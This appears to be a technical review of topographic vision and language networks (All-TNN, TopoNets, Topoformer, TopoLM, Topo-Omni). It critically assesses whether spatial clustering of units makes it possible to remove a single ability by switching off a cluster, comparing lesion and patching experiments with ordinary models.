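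*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) introduces the all-topographic neural network (All-TNN), which removes weight sharing so that each unit has its own weights. The network has six layers, each with its units arranged on a sheet. Small groups of neighbouring units receive input from the same part of the layer below, and a smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring units' weights.

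The researchers trained the networks on ecoset, a collection of natural images in 565 categories. An ordinary convolutional network classified 43.2% of test images correctly. A network without weight sharing or a smoothness loss scored 36.9%, and All-TNNs scored between 34.5% and 36.0%, depending on the strength of the smoothness loss. Most of the lost accuracy came from removing weight sharing. With the strongest smoothness loss, neighbouring units had almost identical weights, but accuracy was still 35.8%.

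The first layer developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, and the last developed clusters of units that preferred faces, places or tools. Without the smoothness loss, units with different preferences were mixed together, so learning from natural images was not enough to create a map. The broad layout appeared in the first rounds of training, and later training mostly refined it.

Units near the centre of each All-TNN sheet also developed more varied preferences than those near the edge, although this pattern was not built in. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images towards the bottom right, the varied region moved too. The most diverse detectors were where the images contained the most useful information, and switching off uniform regions did less harm than switching off varied ones. Similarly, more neurons in V1 serve the centre of gaze than an equal area of the periphery.

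This arrangement also affected the networks' behaviour. People recognize objects more easily in some positions than in others, and All-TNNs matched these biases better than the control networks did. The result suggests that a spatial layout can reveal how a network divides its units between parts of an image, even if it doesn't separate categories into modules.

### A map made after training

Patches can also appear when the spatial rule has no influence on the network's training. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, arranged the features of an already trained network with a self-organizing map, a sheet of units that each store a set of feature values. For each image, the unit with the closest values is updated so that its values move towards those of the image, and its neighbours' values move in the same direction by smaller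 amounts.

Suppose three units in a row store the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and an image has the value 0.7. The third unit is the closest match. If its value moves halfway to 0.7, it becomes 0.65. If the second unit's value moves a quarter of the way, it becomes 0.475, while the first unit stays at 0.2. After many images, neighbouring units store similar values, and the sheet covers the range of images.

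Doshi and Konkle found that such a map developed large regions for animate and inanimate things and for big and small objects, as well as regions that responded most strongly to faces or scenes. They interpret the brain's patches in the same way, as parts of one smooth map of visual features rather than separately specified modules.

The original network's weights don't change, so its accuracy and the way it divides its work stay the same. A face region on the map therefore shows that the network's features distinguish faces from other things, but not that the network contains a separate face module.

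Self-organizing maps are also less faithful to the brain in some respects. In tests by Margalit and colleagues, a map made from another trained network had about the right number of category patches, but they were too large. Blauch and colleagues point out that a self-organizing map only arranges features, so it can't explain how a series of areas transforms an image step by step.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

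The usual test of accuracy is ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Margalit and colleagues' model scored 4.6 percentage points lower on it because of the smoothness loss. Deb and colleagues designed TopoLoss partly to avoid such drops. It compares maps of weights with blurred copies. In convolutional networks, their sheet holds the shared feature detectors instead of a unit for every place in the image, so they could keep weight sharing.

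For a fairer comparison with the model of Margalit and colleagues, the TopoNets researchers trained a ResNet-18 with TopoLoss in eight places, as in that model. Its accuracy was 3% lower than an ordinary network's, compared with a 6% drop for the earlier model. The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the appendix gives the earlier model's drop as 5%, which is closer to the published value. TopoNets also learned from labels, unlike the earlier model. With TopoLoss in all 19 convolutional layers, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 7%.

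Stronger smoothness reduced accuracy much more, by 25% at the highest setting, though this was less than the 41% drop in LLCNN-G, an earlier model that Deb and colleagues used for comparison. A larger network can make up for a mild penalty, as a ResNet-50 with weak TopoLoss was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18. Deb and colleagues had no ImageNet results for the interactive topographic network or All-TNN, so their accuracy on this test is unknown.

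The approach also extends to vision transformers, which let distant parts of an image interact within a layer. Deb and colleagues trained one with TopoLoss, and it was more accurate than their ResNet-18 models at similar levels of smoothness. *Topographic Vision Transformers* (2025) adapts Margalit and colleagues' method to vision transformers and reports high accuracy, realistic maps and less wiring within and between layers.

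TopoNets reproduced some of the brain's layout even though they were trained with labels. Their maps of face and body preferences were alike (similarity 0.79), while their maps of face and scene preferences were opposed (−0.41). Training with labels therefore doesn't always prevent realistic category maps, although it did with the smoothness loss and weight that Margalit and colleagues tested.

Better maps did not reliably make the units respond more like neurons. The table shows scores on BrainScore, a set of tests that compare networks with recordings and scans of the visual system. Higher scores are better, and τ is the strength of TopoLoss. V2 and V4 lie between V1 and IT.

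| Network | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.691 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.595 |
| TopoNet, τ = 10 | 0.712 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.572 |
| TopoNet, τ = 50 | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.355 | 0.537 |
| Margalit and colleagues | 0.693 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.426 |

The TopoNet with τ = 10 beat the earlier model in all four areas. But the ordinary network matched the TopoNet in V2 and beat it in IT, the region with the face patches. The clearest gain from topography was in V4.

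Margalit and colleagues also found that the spatial loss made no clear difference when they predicted brain responses from weighted combinations of units, but that it helped when they matched each small piece of brain tissue with a single unit. A weighted combination can recover a signal that is spread over many units, so it can hide differences in what individual units do. Spatial training may therefore change how a network distributes information among its units more than what information it has.

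### Faces and objects, but not hands and tools

These models were designed mainly to represent the ventral side of the visual system, and one of their limits appears in a neighbouring region. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 people as they looked at faces, bodies, hands, tools, other graspable objects such as bottles, and objects too large to grasp. They then ran the same images through five copies of Margalit and colleagues' model.

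On the ventral side of the brain, areas for body parts and areas for objects did not overlap. On the left lateral side, the layout followed each category's role in action, with preferences changing gradually from bodies to hands, then to tools and other graspable objects. The overlap between the areas for hands and tools covered 45% of the smaller area, even though hands are part of a living body and tools are not. The area for hands did not overlap with the area for other graspable objects, so being easy to hold doesn't explain the overlap between hands and tools. People use both hands and tools to act on other objects.

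The model reproduced the division between animate and inanimate things. On a scale where 0.5 means no relationship, the overlap was 0.68 between preferences for different body parts, 0.74 between preferences for different kinds of object, and 0.51 between preferences for body parts and objects. But hands overlapped with tools no more than with other graspable objects (0.59 in both cases), and the model showed no gradient by action. It also did not reproduce the ventral side's stronger response to large objects than to tools.

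Poor placement of the units is unlikely to be the main reason. Cortinovis and colleagues also tested two networks whose units had no positions, one trained to recognize objects and the other to recognize actions in videos. Neither represented the images according to action. A spatial penalty can arrange only the distinctions that a network has learned, so a better layout rule alone probably wouldn't fix this. The networks might lack experience of using tools, or of seeing hands and tools together, but the researchers didn't test either explanation.

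### Patches with gradual borders

Maps of these models often show patches with clear outlines, but the outlines depend on a threshold. Suppose nine units in a row have face-preference scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a face patch includes every unit that scores 3 or above, it has three units, and if the threshold is lowered to 2, it has five. The scores change by one from each unit to the next, so there is no sharp border at either threshold.

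The vision models are organised more like a gradient than a set of sealed modules. In the interactive topographic network, the similarity of two units' responses fell smoothly with the distance between them, even when all the images showed objects. The patches also had internal structure, with different parts of the face region responding more strongly to male or female faces. Units inside the face region, as well as outside it, carried information about whether an object was animate.

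Blauch and colleagues trained a program to identify images from the activity of small groups of neighboring units, each containing about 10% of the units in the last area. Using any one group, the program could tell individual faces apart at well above chance, and it could do the same for individual objects and scenes. It was more accurate for a category when the group was inside that category's patch.

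They then switched off a circle of units, making up 20% of the last area, at the centre of each patch. This impaired recognition of that patch's category most, but it also significantly impaired recognition of the other two. Because the circles might have cut into neighbouring patches, the researchers repeated the test by removing the units most selective for each category, regardless of position. Recognition of the other categories still got worse, so even these units helped the network recognize the other categories, and irregular borders could explain only part of the overlap.

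## Topographic language models

Designers of topographic language models start with arbitrary layouts of units and rely on training to make them meaningful. In a vision model, units that respond to neighbouring parts of an image can start out near each other on the sheet. But every unit in a language model processes every token (a word or piece of a word), so a token's place in the sentence can't determine where a unit should go.

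### Where a transformer can hold a sheet

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream and updates it in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Both layers take the stream as input and add their outputs to it.

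Layers read and write the residual stream only through weights, so the stream has no natural layout. We could replace two of its numbers, u and v, with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, adjust the weights of every layer to match, and get the same answers after minor changes to the normalization steps. This change mixes units together, whereas permutation symmetry only reorders them. Two networks that behave identically could therefore have completely different maps of the stream.

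The hidden units of a feed-forward layer are better candidates for a sheet. Each applies a nonlinear function to its own sum, so mixing two of them would generally change the network's output, and only their order is arbitrary. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, just before they join the residual stream, are another option. We could mix these as freely as the stream's own numbers, but a smoothness loss depends on how individual units respond, so it favours some mixtures over others.

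The model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* gives the stream itself a spatial layout. After each layer, an extra set of weights converts the stream into the units of a sheet, and a second set converts it back before the next layer. Training adjusts the conversion, so it can separate mixed signals. If the stream contains a + b and a − b, for example, the sheet can have one unit for a and another for b. Because the second set of weights reverses the first, training could lower the smoothness loss partly by changing only the conversion, so a more orderly sheet doesn't necessarily mean that the rest of the model has changed.

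### Local attention in Topoformer

A sheet can also be used in attention layers. Each token has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers of equal length. The layer multiplies one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, and the sum of the products determines how much information the first token takes from the second. The order of the entries doesn't matter as long as it is the same in both lists.

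Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2024), in *Topoformer*, made the order matter. They placed the entries on a square grid and multiplied each key entry by the sum of the query entries in a circle around it:

standard score = Σ kⱼ × qⱼ
spatial score = Σ kⱼ × (sum of qᵢ over all i near j)

Suppose a query has four entries in a row, and each circle covers an entry and its immediate neighbours. The query 1, 1, −1, −1 gives the sums 2, 1, −1, −2. The query 1, −1, 1, −1 gives only 0, 1, −1, 0, because neighbours with opposite signs cancel. Smooth queries produce a stronger signal, so there is pressure during training to make neighbouring entries alike.

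Topoformer's other change is to the weights at the end of an attention layer, which normally connect every unit to every other but here connect only nearby units. This is a fixed limit on length, like the local wiring in Khona and colleagues' recurrent networks, so training needs no spatial penalty. In preliminary experiments, strong maps developed only when these connections started with large positive weights. Blauch and colleagues had similarly found that short connections produced much clearer maps of vision when the connections between areas were excitatory.

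Transformers usually divide attention among several heads, each with its own queries and keys. Topoformer uses a single head, because separate heads would each have their own map, with no order among the maps.

Binhuraib and colleagues first trained a one-layer model with 400 units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The unmodified model was 83% accurate. Accuracy fell to 81% with pooled queries and to 75% when the output connections were also local. Larger query pools lowered accuracy, probably because summing many entries discards detail. The reach of the output connections made no measurable difference to accuracy.

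They then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. On GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another, an ordinary BERT with several heads averaged 78.1, one with a single head 76.9, and Topoformer 75.3. Using a single head accounts for almost half of the drop. The spatial changes lowered the score most on rating how similar two sentences are, from 82.1 to 75.1.

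Binhuraib and colleagues interpreted the maps using eight sets of 76 sentences, with each set divided into two contrasting halves. Clear patches appeared for animate versus inanimate subjects, concrete versus abstract meanings, and seeing versus moving. Patches for grammatical contrasts, such as correct versus incorrect verb endings, were weak.

The strength of a patch may depend more on how many words differ between the sentences than on whether the difference is one of meaning or grammar. The sentences about animals and objects differed in most of their words, while the grammar sentences came in pairs that differed in only one, so comparing them isn't a fair test of whether the map contains meaning but little grammar. One set tested meaning with similarly matched pairs, such as "A sunflower has yellow petals" and "A peanut has yellow petals", and its patches were weak too.

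Binhuraib and colleagues also scanned five people who were reading 1,000 six-word sentences. The researchers used 80% of the sentences to find patterns of activity that rose and fell together in Topoformer and the brain's language areas, then tested the patterns on the rest. The two strongest patterns generally appeared in the test sentences too. Topoformer matched the language areas better than an untrained model did, and better than it matched areas outside the language network. Its spatial design made the shared patterns visible as maps, but an ordinary transformer matched the brain equally well.

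### A smoothness loss in every layer

TopoLM does not limit wiring. Rathi and colleagues trained it with the relative smoothness loss, which is lower when nearby units respond alike. The model resembles the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and has 12 blocks with 16 attention heads each. Each block has two sheets of 28 × 28 units, which hold the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers before they join the residual stream. Each of the 24 sheets has its own random layout, to stop the model from satisfying the loss by passing one pattern from layer to layer.

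To save computation, each training step compares units only within five small squares on each sheet, which contain at most 36,300 of the sheet's 306,936 pairs of units (12%). Rathi and colleagues found that the number and size of the squares had little effect on task performance or the maps.

TopoLM and an otherwise identical model without the smoothness loss were trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, and the table compares the two. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the validation loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

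| Measure | TopoLM | Without smoothness loss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| Perplexity | 21.6 | 19.4 |
| BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain alignment | 0.78 | 0.80 |

TopoLM's perplexity is 11.5% higher than the ordinary model's. It also scores lower on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 0.50, and TopoLM's margin above that is about a fifth smaller than the ordinary model's.

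After extra training on each GLUE task, however, TopoLM scored three points higher than the model without the smoothness loss. Rathi and colleagues suggest that this loss kept TopoLM from overfitting, but they trained only one model of each kind, so the gap could also be due to chance. The difference in brain alignment between the two models was not statistically significant.

To find the units most involved in language, Rathi and colleagues used a test from neuroscience that compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. Using 160 of each, they found patches in many layers that responded more strongly to the sentences. These patches responded similarly to one another on other kinds of text, as different parts of the human language network do. However, the brain responds more strongly to a normal sentence than to a list of unconnected words, and TopoLM did not.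 The ordinary model also failed to reproduce this pattern, so the smoothness loss is probably not the cause.

### Nouns, verbs and blurred maps

TopoLM's best-known result is that units that respond more strongly to nouns and units that respond more strongly to verbs form separate clusters. Rathi and colleagues measured this clustering with Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring units have similar preferences. They used words from an experiment in which 22 people heard pairs of nouns or verbs while in a scanner.

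| | Before blurring | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Without smoothness loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The human brain scored 0.96. Each measurement from a scanner combines the activity of many neighbouring neurons. To imitate this, Rathi and colleagues blurred the models' activity before calculating the figures on the right.

Blurring raises Moran's I even when there are no clusters, because the blurred values of neighbouring units are averages over many of the same units. On a large grid of random values, the blur used here would give a score of about 0.60, which is what the ordinary model got. That score is therefore not evidence that the ordinary model has clusters, and much of TopoLM's 0.81 also comes from the blur. The scores before blurring, which better reflect the effect of training, show that the smoothness loss had a real effect but that TopoLM's map is much less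 orderly before blurring than after. The brain's score comes from a scan averaged over the whole group, so some of its smoothness may also come from the measurement.

Moran's I also doesn't measure how strong the preferences are, so dividing every unit's preference by 100 leaves the score unchanged. When Rathi and colleagues ran the noun and verb test on the BERT version of Topoformer, it scored 0.66 before blurring, higher than TopoLM's score, although only about 11% of its units had a statistically significant preference. On a second set of words it scored at least 0.60, although none of its units had a significant preference. Its map was smooth, but most of the differences it showed were too small to distinguish from noise.

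The second set of words contained 40 each of concrete nouns such as "rice", abstract nouns such as "clue", concrete verbs such as "knit" and abstract verbs such as "heal". TopoLM's noun and verb map scored 0.80 for concrete words but only 0.23 for abstract ones, and human brain scans show a similar difference. The clusters seem closer to a distinction between things and physical actions than to one between parts of speech, which should have produced clusters for abstract words too.

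In the first set, every noun came with "the" and every verb with "to", so the model could have been responding to those small words. This is unlikely, because the clusters became clearer when Rathi and colleagues removed the words.

### Smooth weights in feed-forward layers

Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss, their penalty for differences between neighbouring units' weights, to two language models of about 125 million parameters each. They trained GPT-Neo-125M on Wikipedia and NanoGPT on 10 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages that Rathi and colleagues used. They placed the hidden units of each feed-forward layer on the sheet because earlier research suggests that these layers store much of a model's knowledge, while attention patterns change with each text. This makes their sheet the most promising of the three for finding and editing knowledge of one subject.

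On BLiMP, the GPT-Neo models trained with TopoLoss did about as well as the one trained without it, and the NanoGPT models did nearly as well as their baseline. The drop in performance may be smaller than in TopoLM because of the penalty itself, or because it was applied to only one set of weights per block. The two studies also used different training set-ups, so comparing their results doesn't show which explanation is right.

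Across the language models, smoothness and effective dimensionality had a correlation of −0.96. The correlation between dimensionality and BLiMP accuracy was 0.37 and not significant, but Deb and colleagues trained only nine models, including the two without TopoLoss, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

As in the vision models, TopoLoss made GPT-Neo more tolerant of losing its smallest weights. Deb and colleagues also treated the weights of each topographic layer as an image and shrank it by 80%. This cut the whole model from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters, and the smoothest models largely kept their performance.

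That result is useful for compression, but it follows closely from the training. TopoLoss blurs a map of weights by first shrinking it to a ninth as many values. The compression test kept a fifth, so training had already rewarded the models for maps that withstand more shrinking than the test applied. The result provides little evidence about whether the remaining units have separate functions.

Deb and colleagues also mapped how long a word keeps influencing each unit. They swapped words at different distances in the text, measured the change in the unit's response and fitted the formula

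influence after n more words = c × (n + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) × e^(−bn)

The left part fades slowly and the right part quickly, and c, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. If a and b are both 1, the slow part falls to a tenth of its starting value after nine words, and the fast part to about one eight-thousandth. Fast-fading units were most common in early layers and slow-fading units in middle layers. Within a layer, units of the same kind formed clusters, and another cluster fitted neither pattern. Researchers have found similar differences in how long neurons in the human language network retain words.

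### Word types and abilities

None of these clusters is an obvious target for removing a single ability. A model needs nouns and verbs to discuss chemistry or cooking, and it needs both short and long memory for words in almost any text. Removing the units that respond most strongly to language about physical actions might make the model worse at cooking instructions, but it would probably also make it worse at sports reports and repair manuals.

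Researchers chose most of these contrasts because neuroscientists had already tested them in people, which makes sense for a model of the brain. So the absence of chemistry or medicine clusters from the published maps is not evidence that the models lack them.

Individual units may still respond to several categories. In Topoformer, the average pattern of activity was almost the same for animate and inanimate sentences, and the patches came from small deviations from that shared pattern. Ordinary models had the same overlap. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* found that a weight-smoothness loss did not make single units in a vision transformer more selective. Average selectivity was 0.234 without the loss and 0.236 with its strongest setting, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that a unit responds to a single category of image. The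 same experiment has not been done on a language model.

The multimodal model from 2026 comes closer to mapping abilities. It is also much larger, because it was built from a pretrained model with about three billion parameters. Its language sheet has clusters that respond more strongly to sentences than to made-up words (by 1.39 standard deviations), to arithmetic problems than to questions about stories (0.54), and to questions about people's false beliefs than to questions about outdated photographs (0.15).

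The strongest of these preferences comes from comparing the two most different kinds of text, as in Topoformer. Arithmetic problems contain many number words, so a cluster that prefers them may be responding to the numbers rather than doing the calculation. The questions about beliefs and photographs are much better matched, because both require reasoning about something that is no longer true. Comparing them therefore gives the best evidence for an ability, but it produced by far the weakest preference.

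A search for a chemistry cluster would have the same problem. Units that respond more to chemistry textbooks than to cookbooks might only be responding to technical vocabulary. A better test would compare responses to chemistry and cooking questions with similar vocabulary, such as why salt dissolves in water and how much salt to add to the water for pasta. It would also check whether the same cluster responds to chemistry questions with entirely different words.

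## Whether switching off a cluster removes one ability

Removing a model's chemistry ability takes more than finding a cluster that responds to chemistry questions. The plan to cut the cluster out depends on four claims: units with similar responses are close together, their activity causes the behaviour rather than just accompanying it, the model's other abilities don't depend on them, and ordinary training would not have produced a group that is just as easy to remove.

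The topographic models show that spatial training puts similar units together. Testing the other three claims requires experiments that change a network and measure the effect on several abilities, and few researchers have run them. BIMT's knockouts in modular addition are little help because that network had only one ability.

### Suppressing faces in Topo-Omni

The most ambitious test used Topo-Omni, the multimodal model from June 2026 that puts vision, sound and language on one sheet. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* describes how its designers built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model with about three billion parameters. It has 32 layers for vision, 32 for sound and 36 for language. They trained it further on 4,364 videos, using the original model's descriptions as the correct answers. This let the smoothness loss rearrange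 the units while the model kept most of its abilities.

The researchers located regions in the vision layers that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or objects. For each category, they calculated how much more each unit responded, on average, to that category than to everything else. They suppressed a region by subtracting these differences from the activity of its most selective 10% of units, and stimulated it by adding them.

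Suppressing the face region cut accuracy at identifying faces to nearly zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely survived. Suppressing any of the other regions left face identification almost intact. When the researchers instead stimulated 15% of the face-selective units, pushing them in the "face" direction, the model reported a face for nearly every stimulus. The body, scene and object regions had similar but much weaker effects.

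This is good evidence that the face region influences the model's answers. The body region responded about as strongly to faces as to bodies, but suppressing it did little harm to face identification, so a region's responses alone are a poor guide to what it causes.

The paper concludes that the face region is necessary for seeing faces and selective in its role. Selectivity is harder to establish by subtracting a fixed amount from each unit's response, because this doesn't switch the unit off. Suppose a unit's average response is 5 to faces, 0 to beaches and 2 to forests. If these are the only images, its average response to images without faces is 1, and the difference between faces and the rest is 5 − 1 = 4. Subtracting 4 lowers the response to faces to 1, the usual level when there is no face. The responses to beaches and forests become −4 and −2, which are still 2 apart, so later layers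 may still be able to use the unit to distinguish the two scenes. Switching the unit off would make all three responses 0.

Suppression can exaggerate the damage to faces because it supplies false evidence instead of no evidence. It can also hide damage to other categories because it preserves most of the other information in the same units. The units probably carry such information, since the face region's average preference for faces was only 0.36 standard deviations. If responses follow bell curves of equal width, a unit with that preference would respond more strongly to a random face than to a random non-face only about 60% of the time. When Blauch and colleagues switched off the face patch in their network completely, recognition of objects and scenes also got worse.

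The researchers could easily have made a comparison with ordinary training, because they had already fine-tuned a twin of Topo-Omni on the same videos without the smoothness loss. The twin had about as many selective units, with preferences about as strong, but they were scattered over the sheet. The researchers report no suppression test on the twin, although they acknowledge that similar interventions are possible in models without a spatial layout. The intervention needs only a list of units and a number to subtract from each, so the twin's scattered face units might be just as easy to suppress.

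Blocking the sight of faces is also different from removing knowledge of them. All the suppressed units were in the vision layers, but Topo-Omni had face-selective units in its language layers too, so it could presumably still answer written questions about faces. Removing knowledge of a subject like chemistry would mostly mean suppressing units in the language layers, where the evidence for clusters is weakest. The smoothness loss improved clustering much less for language, arithmetic and reasoning about beliefs than for vision and sound, perhaps because the training videos contained pictures and sound while the tests used text. The researchers did not report suppressing any of those language clusters.

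### Sixteen units in three networks

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* includes networks trained without a spatial loss. The researchers trained small vision transformers to sort photographs into 100 classes, using three strengths of a loss that makes neighbouring units' weights similar. They trained three networks at each strength, with different random starting weights.

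One test used the 16 units that responded most strongly to each of 20 classes. While the network processed a picture from another class, those units' activity was replaced with their activity on a picture of the chosen class. The patching ratio is the resulting change in the output scores divided by the change from copying 16 random units. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chosen units matter no more than random ones.

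| Strength of smoothness loss | Patching ratio | Average distance between the 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

The distances between the 16 units don't support the paper's description of them as a topographic cluster. The researchers chose the units by activity, not position, from a sheet of 16 × 24 units. On average, units in a random set of 16 are 10.62 grid steps apart, and units in a 4 × 4 block are 2.1 steps apart. With the strongest loss, the chosen units were only 6% closer together than without it. The weaker loss didn't significantly change the distances, yet it produced more than half of the rise in the patching ratio. Units moving closer together therefore doesn't explain most of the concentration of causal effects.

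Redundancy is one possible explanation. With the strongest loss, the number of independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in activity fell from 167 to 142. Units that respond alike may also push the output scores the same way, so copying 16 of them would have a large combined effect, while the effects of 16 unrelated units would partly cancel. The ratio could then rise without any class getting its own module.

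The loss hardly changed the selectivity of individual units. The share scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, or from one unit to three on a sheet of 384.

The paper also overstates its statistical evidence by treating each combination of class and seed as a separate observation. This gives 60 observations per setting and a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between 1.68 and 2.79. But the 20 ratios from one network depend on the same trained weights. If a random start leads one network to concentrate its signals in a few units, many of its 20 ratios are likely to rise together. Measuring more classes improves the estimate for that network but provides no further evidence about what the training method would do from another start.

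A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that 60 such ratios are worth:

effective number = 60 / (1 + 19ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between ratios from the same network, and 19 is the number of other classes measured in it. The 60 ratios are equivalent to 60 independent ones if ρ is 0, 12.5 if ρ is 0.2, and 3 if ρ is 1. The paper doesn't report ρ. Its test on the seeds' averages, which avoids the problem of correlated ratios, gave p = 0.082. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a test with three seeds could easily miss a real effect. The three networks with the strongest loss had average ratios of 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, compared with an average of 1.68 without the loss, so the increase is probably real, though more training runs are needed to confirm it.

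This result may not hold for every network either. In a smaller, four-layer transformer, the ratio never exceeded 1.42, which is lower than the larger network's ratio when that network was trained without a smoothness loss. The researchers trained only one small network per setting, and these networks also differed from the larger one in width, accuracy and length of training.

Even a secure result would provide little evidence about the effect of removing a group of units. The patching ratio measures how much the group affects the output when it receives activity from the chosen class. It doesn't measure how well the network recognizes the other 99 classes without those units. A unit could be among the top 16 for several classes and raise the ratio for each, and switching it off would then impair recognition of them all.

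### Varied and uniform regions

An experiment on All-TNN, the vision network without weight sharing, tests more clearly which units a network can do without. Lu and colleagues measured how varied the preferred edge orientations were in each small window of the first layer. They then switched off either the 25% of units in the most varied regions or the 25% in the most uniform ones. The table shows how many test images the networks classified correctly.

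| Strength of smoothness loss | No units removed | Varied quarter removed | Uniform quarter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| 100 | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |

In every network with a smoothness loss, removing the varied quarter did far more damage. The natural explanation is that units in varied regions are less redundant, since each may be the only one that detects a particular edge in its part of the image.

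Removing the uniform units still lowered accuracy, by 4.0 percentage points at the weakest setting and 11.2 at the strongest, nearly a third of that network's accuracy. This may be because each group of neighbouring units receives input from a different part of the image, so when a large uniform region is removed, the network loses some information about that part, however similar the units were.

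The position of objects in the images also complicates the comparison. The varied regions receive the middle of the picture, so removing them is a little like covering that part of it. In the network trained on shifted images, whose varied region was off-centre, removing that region cut accuracy from 25% to 3.5%, while removing the uniform region cut it only to 22.1%. This shows that the damage doesn't depend on removing the centre of the sheet. But the objects moved along with the varied region, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the network lost varied detectors or because it lost the part of the image where the objects were. Removing the same places from the network without a smoothness loss would help to separate these explanations.

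These lesion tests also measured overall accuracy, not a single ability. Lu and colleagues say All-TNN makes it possible to switch off the face-selective units in later layers, but they did not do this. Their experiment suggests that switching off only part of a smooth patch may have little effect, so removing an ability would require switching off all the units that could take over.

### Specialized neurons without a map

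The claim that ordinary training would not produce removable groups now looks doubtful. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examined six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all trained without spatial losses. It used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

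Each task consisted of pairs of inputs that differed slightly but had different answers. "The keys" needs the verb "are", for example, and "the key" needs "is". For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, Han and colleagues calculated

score = (activity on original − activity on alternative) × effect of activity on the answer

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "the keys" and 1 for "the key", and each extra unit of activity raises the lead of "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The score would be 0 if the neuron responded equally to both inputs or didn't affect the choice of verb.

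The researchers took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for one task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activity with their values on the alternative input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

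The groups from the different domains were the same size, so the comparison rules out the possibility that removing any important-looking group would do equal harm. Language and physical reasoning show a double dissociation. Removing the language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and changed scores outside language by less than 0.5. Removing the physical reasoning neurons lowered scores by 16.0 points in their own domain and 4.1 in the others. The result was weaker for social reasoning, where scores fell 7.9 points inside the domain and 2.0 outside, a difference that was not statistically significant.

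Tasks within a domain often share vocabulary, so the groups might reflect the words in the questions rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues also compared the tasks by the similarity of their wording, which recovered the four domains much less well than the overlap between neurons did. They then repeated the neuron analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which can handle the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. In that model, language was separate from reasoning, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. TopoLM is about the same size, so its maps may lack clusters for different kinds of reasoning because it can't reason well enough to have any.

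Replacing activity with the value from the alternative input pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so it is misleading in the same way as subtracting the face pattern in Topo-Omni. To measure the size of this effect, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the neurons | Alternative values: same domain | Alternative values: other domains | Zero: same domain | Zero: other domains |
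|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Setting the neurons to zero was still selective, but it did two to six times less damage to the targeted domain. The model kept most of its ability at arithmetic, logic and code after losing its top formal reasoning neurons. If Topo-Omni's face units behave similarly, switching them off would leave much more face recognition than the near-zero result suggests.

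Disabling more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less confined to the target domain. In the same model, replacing the top 0.1% of neurons with alternative values lowered performance by 18.3 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6. Only a few neurons seem to be highly specialized, and many of those ranked below them seem to be shared across domains. A spatial patch large enough to remove an ability completely could well include such shared neurons.

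The four domains are also very broad. Nobody would want to remove all formal reasoning from a model, and the result doesn't show that chemistry and medicine have separate neurons. But it does mean that selective clusters aren't enough to show that topographic training produces specialization. The clusters have to be more selective than a set of scattered neurons from an ordinary model.

### A fair comparison

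A better experiment would start with two sets of models, one trained with a spatial loss and one without, that have the same design, the same data and similar accuracy. Each set needs several training runs, each counted once. A third set with a plain L1 penalty would be worth adding, because Shi and colleagues found that sparsity alone can separate the weights for different tasks.

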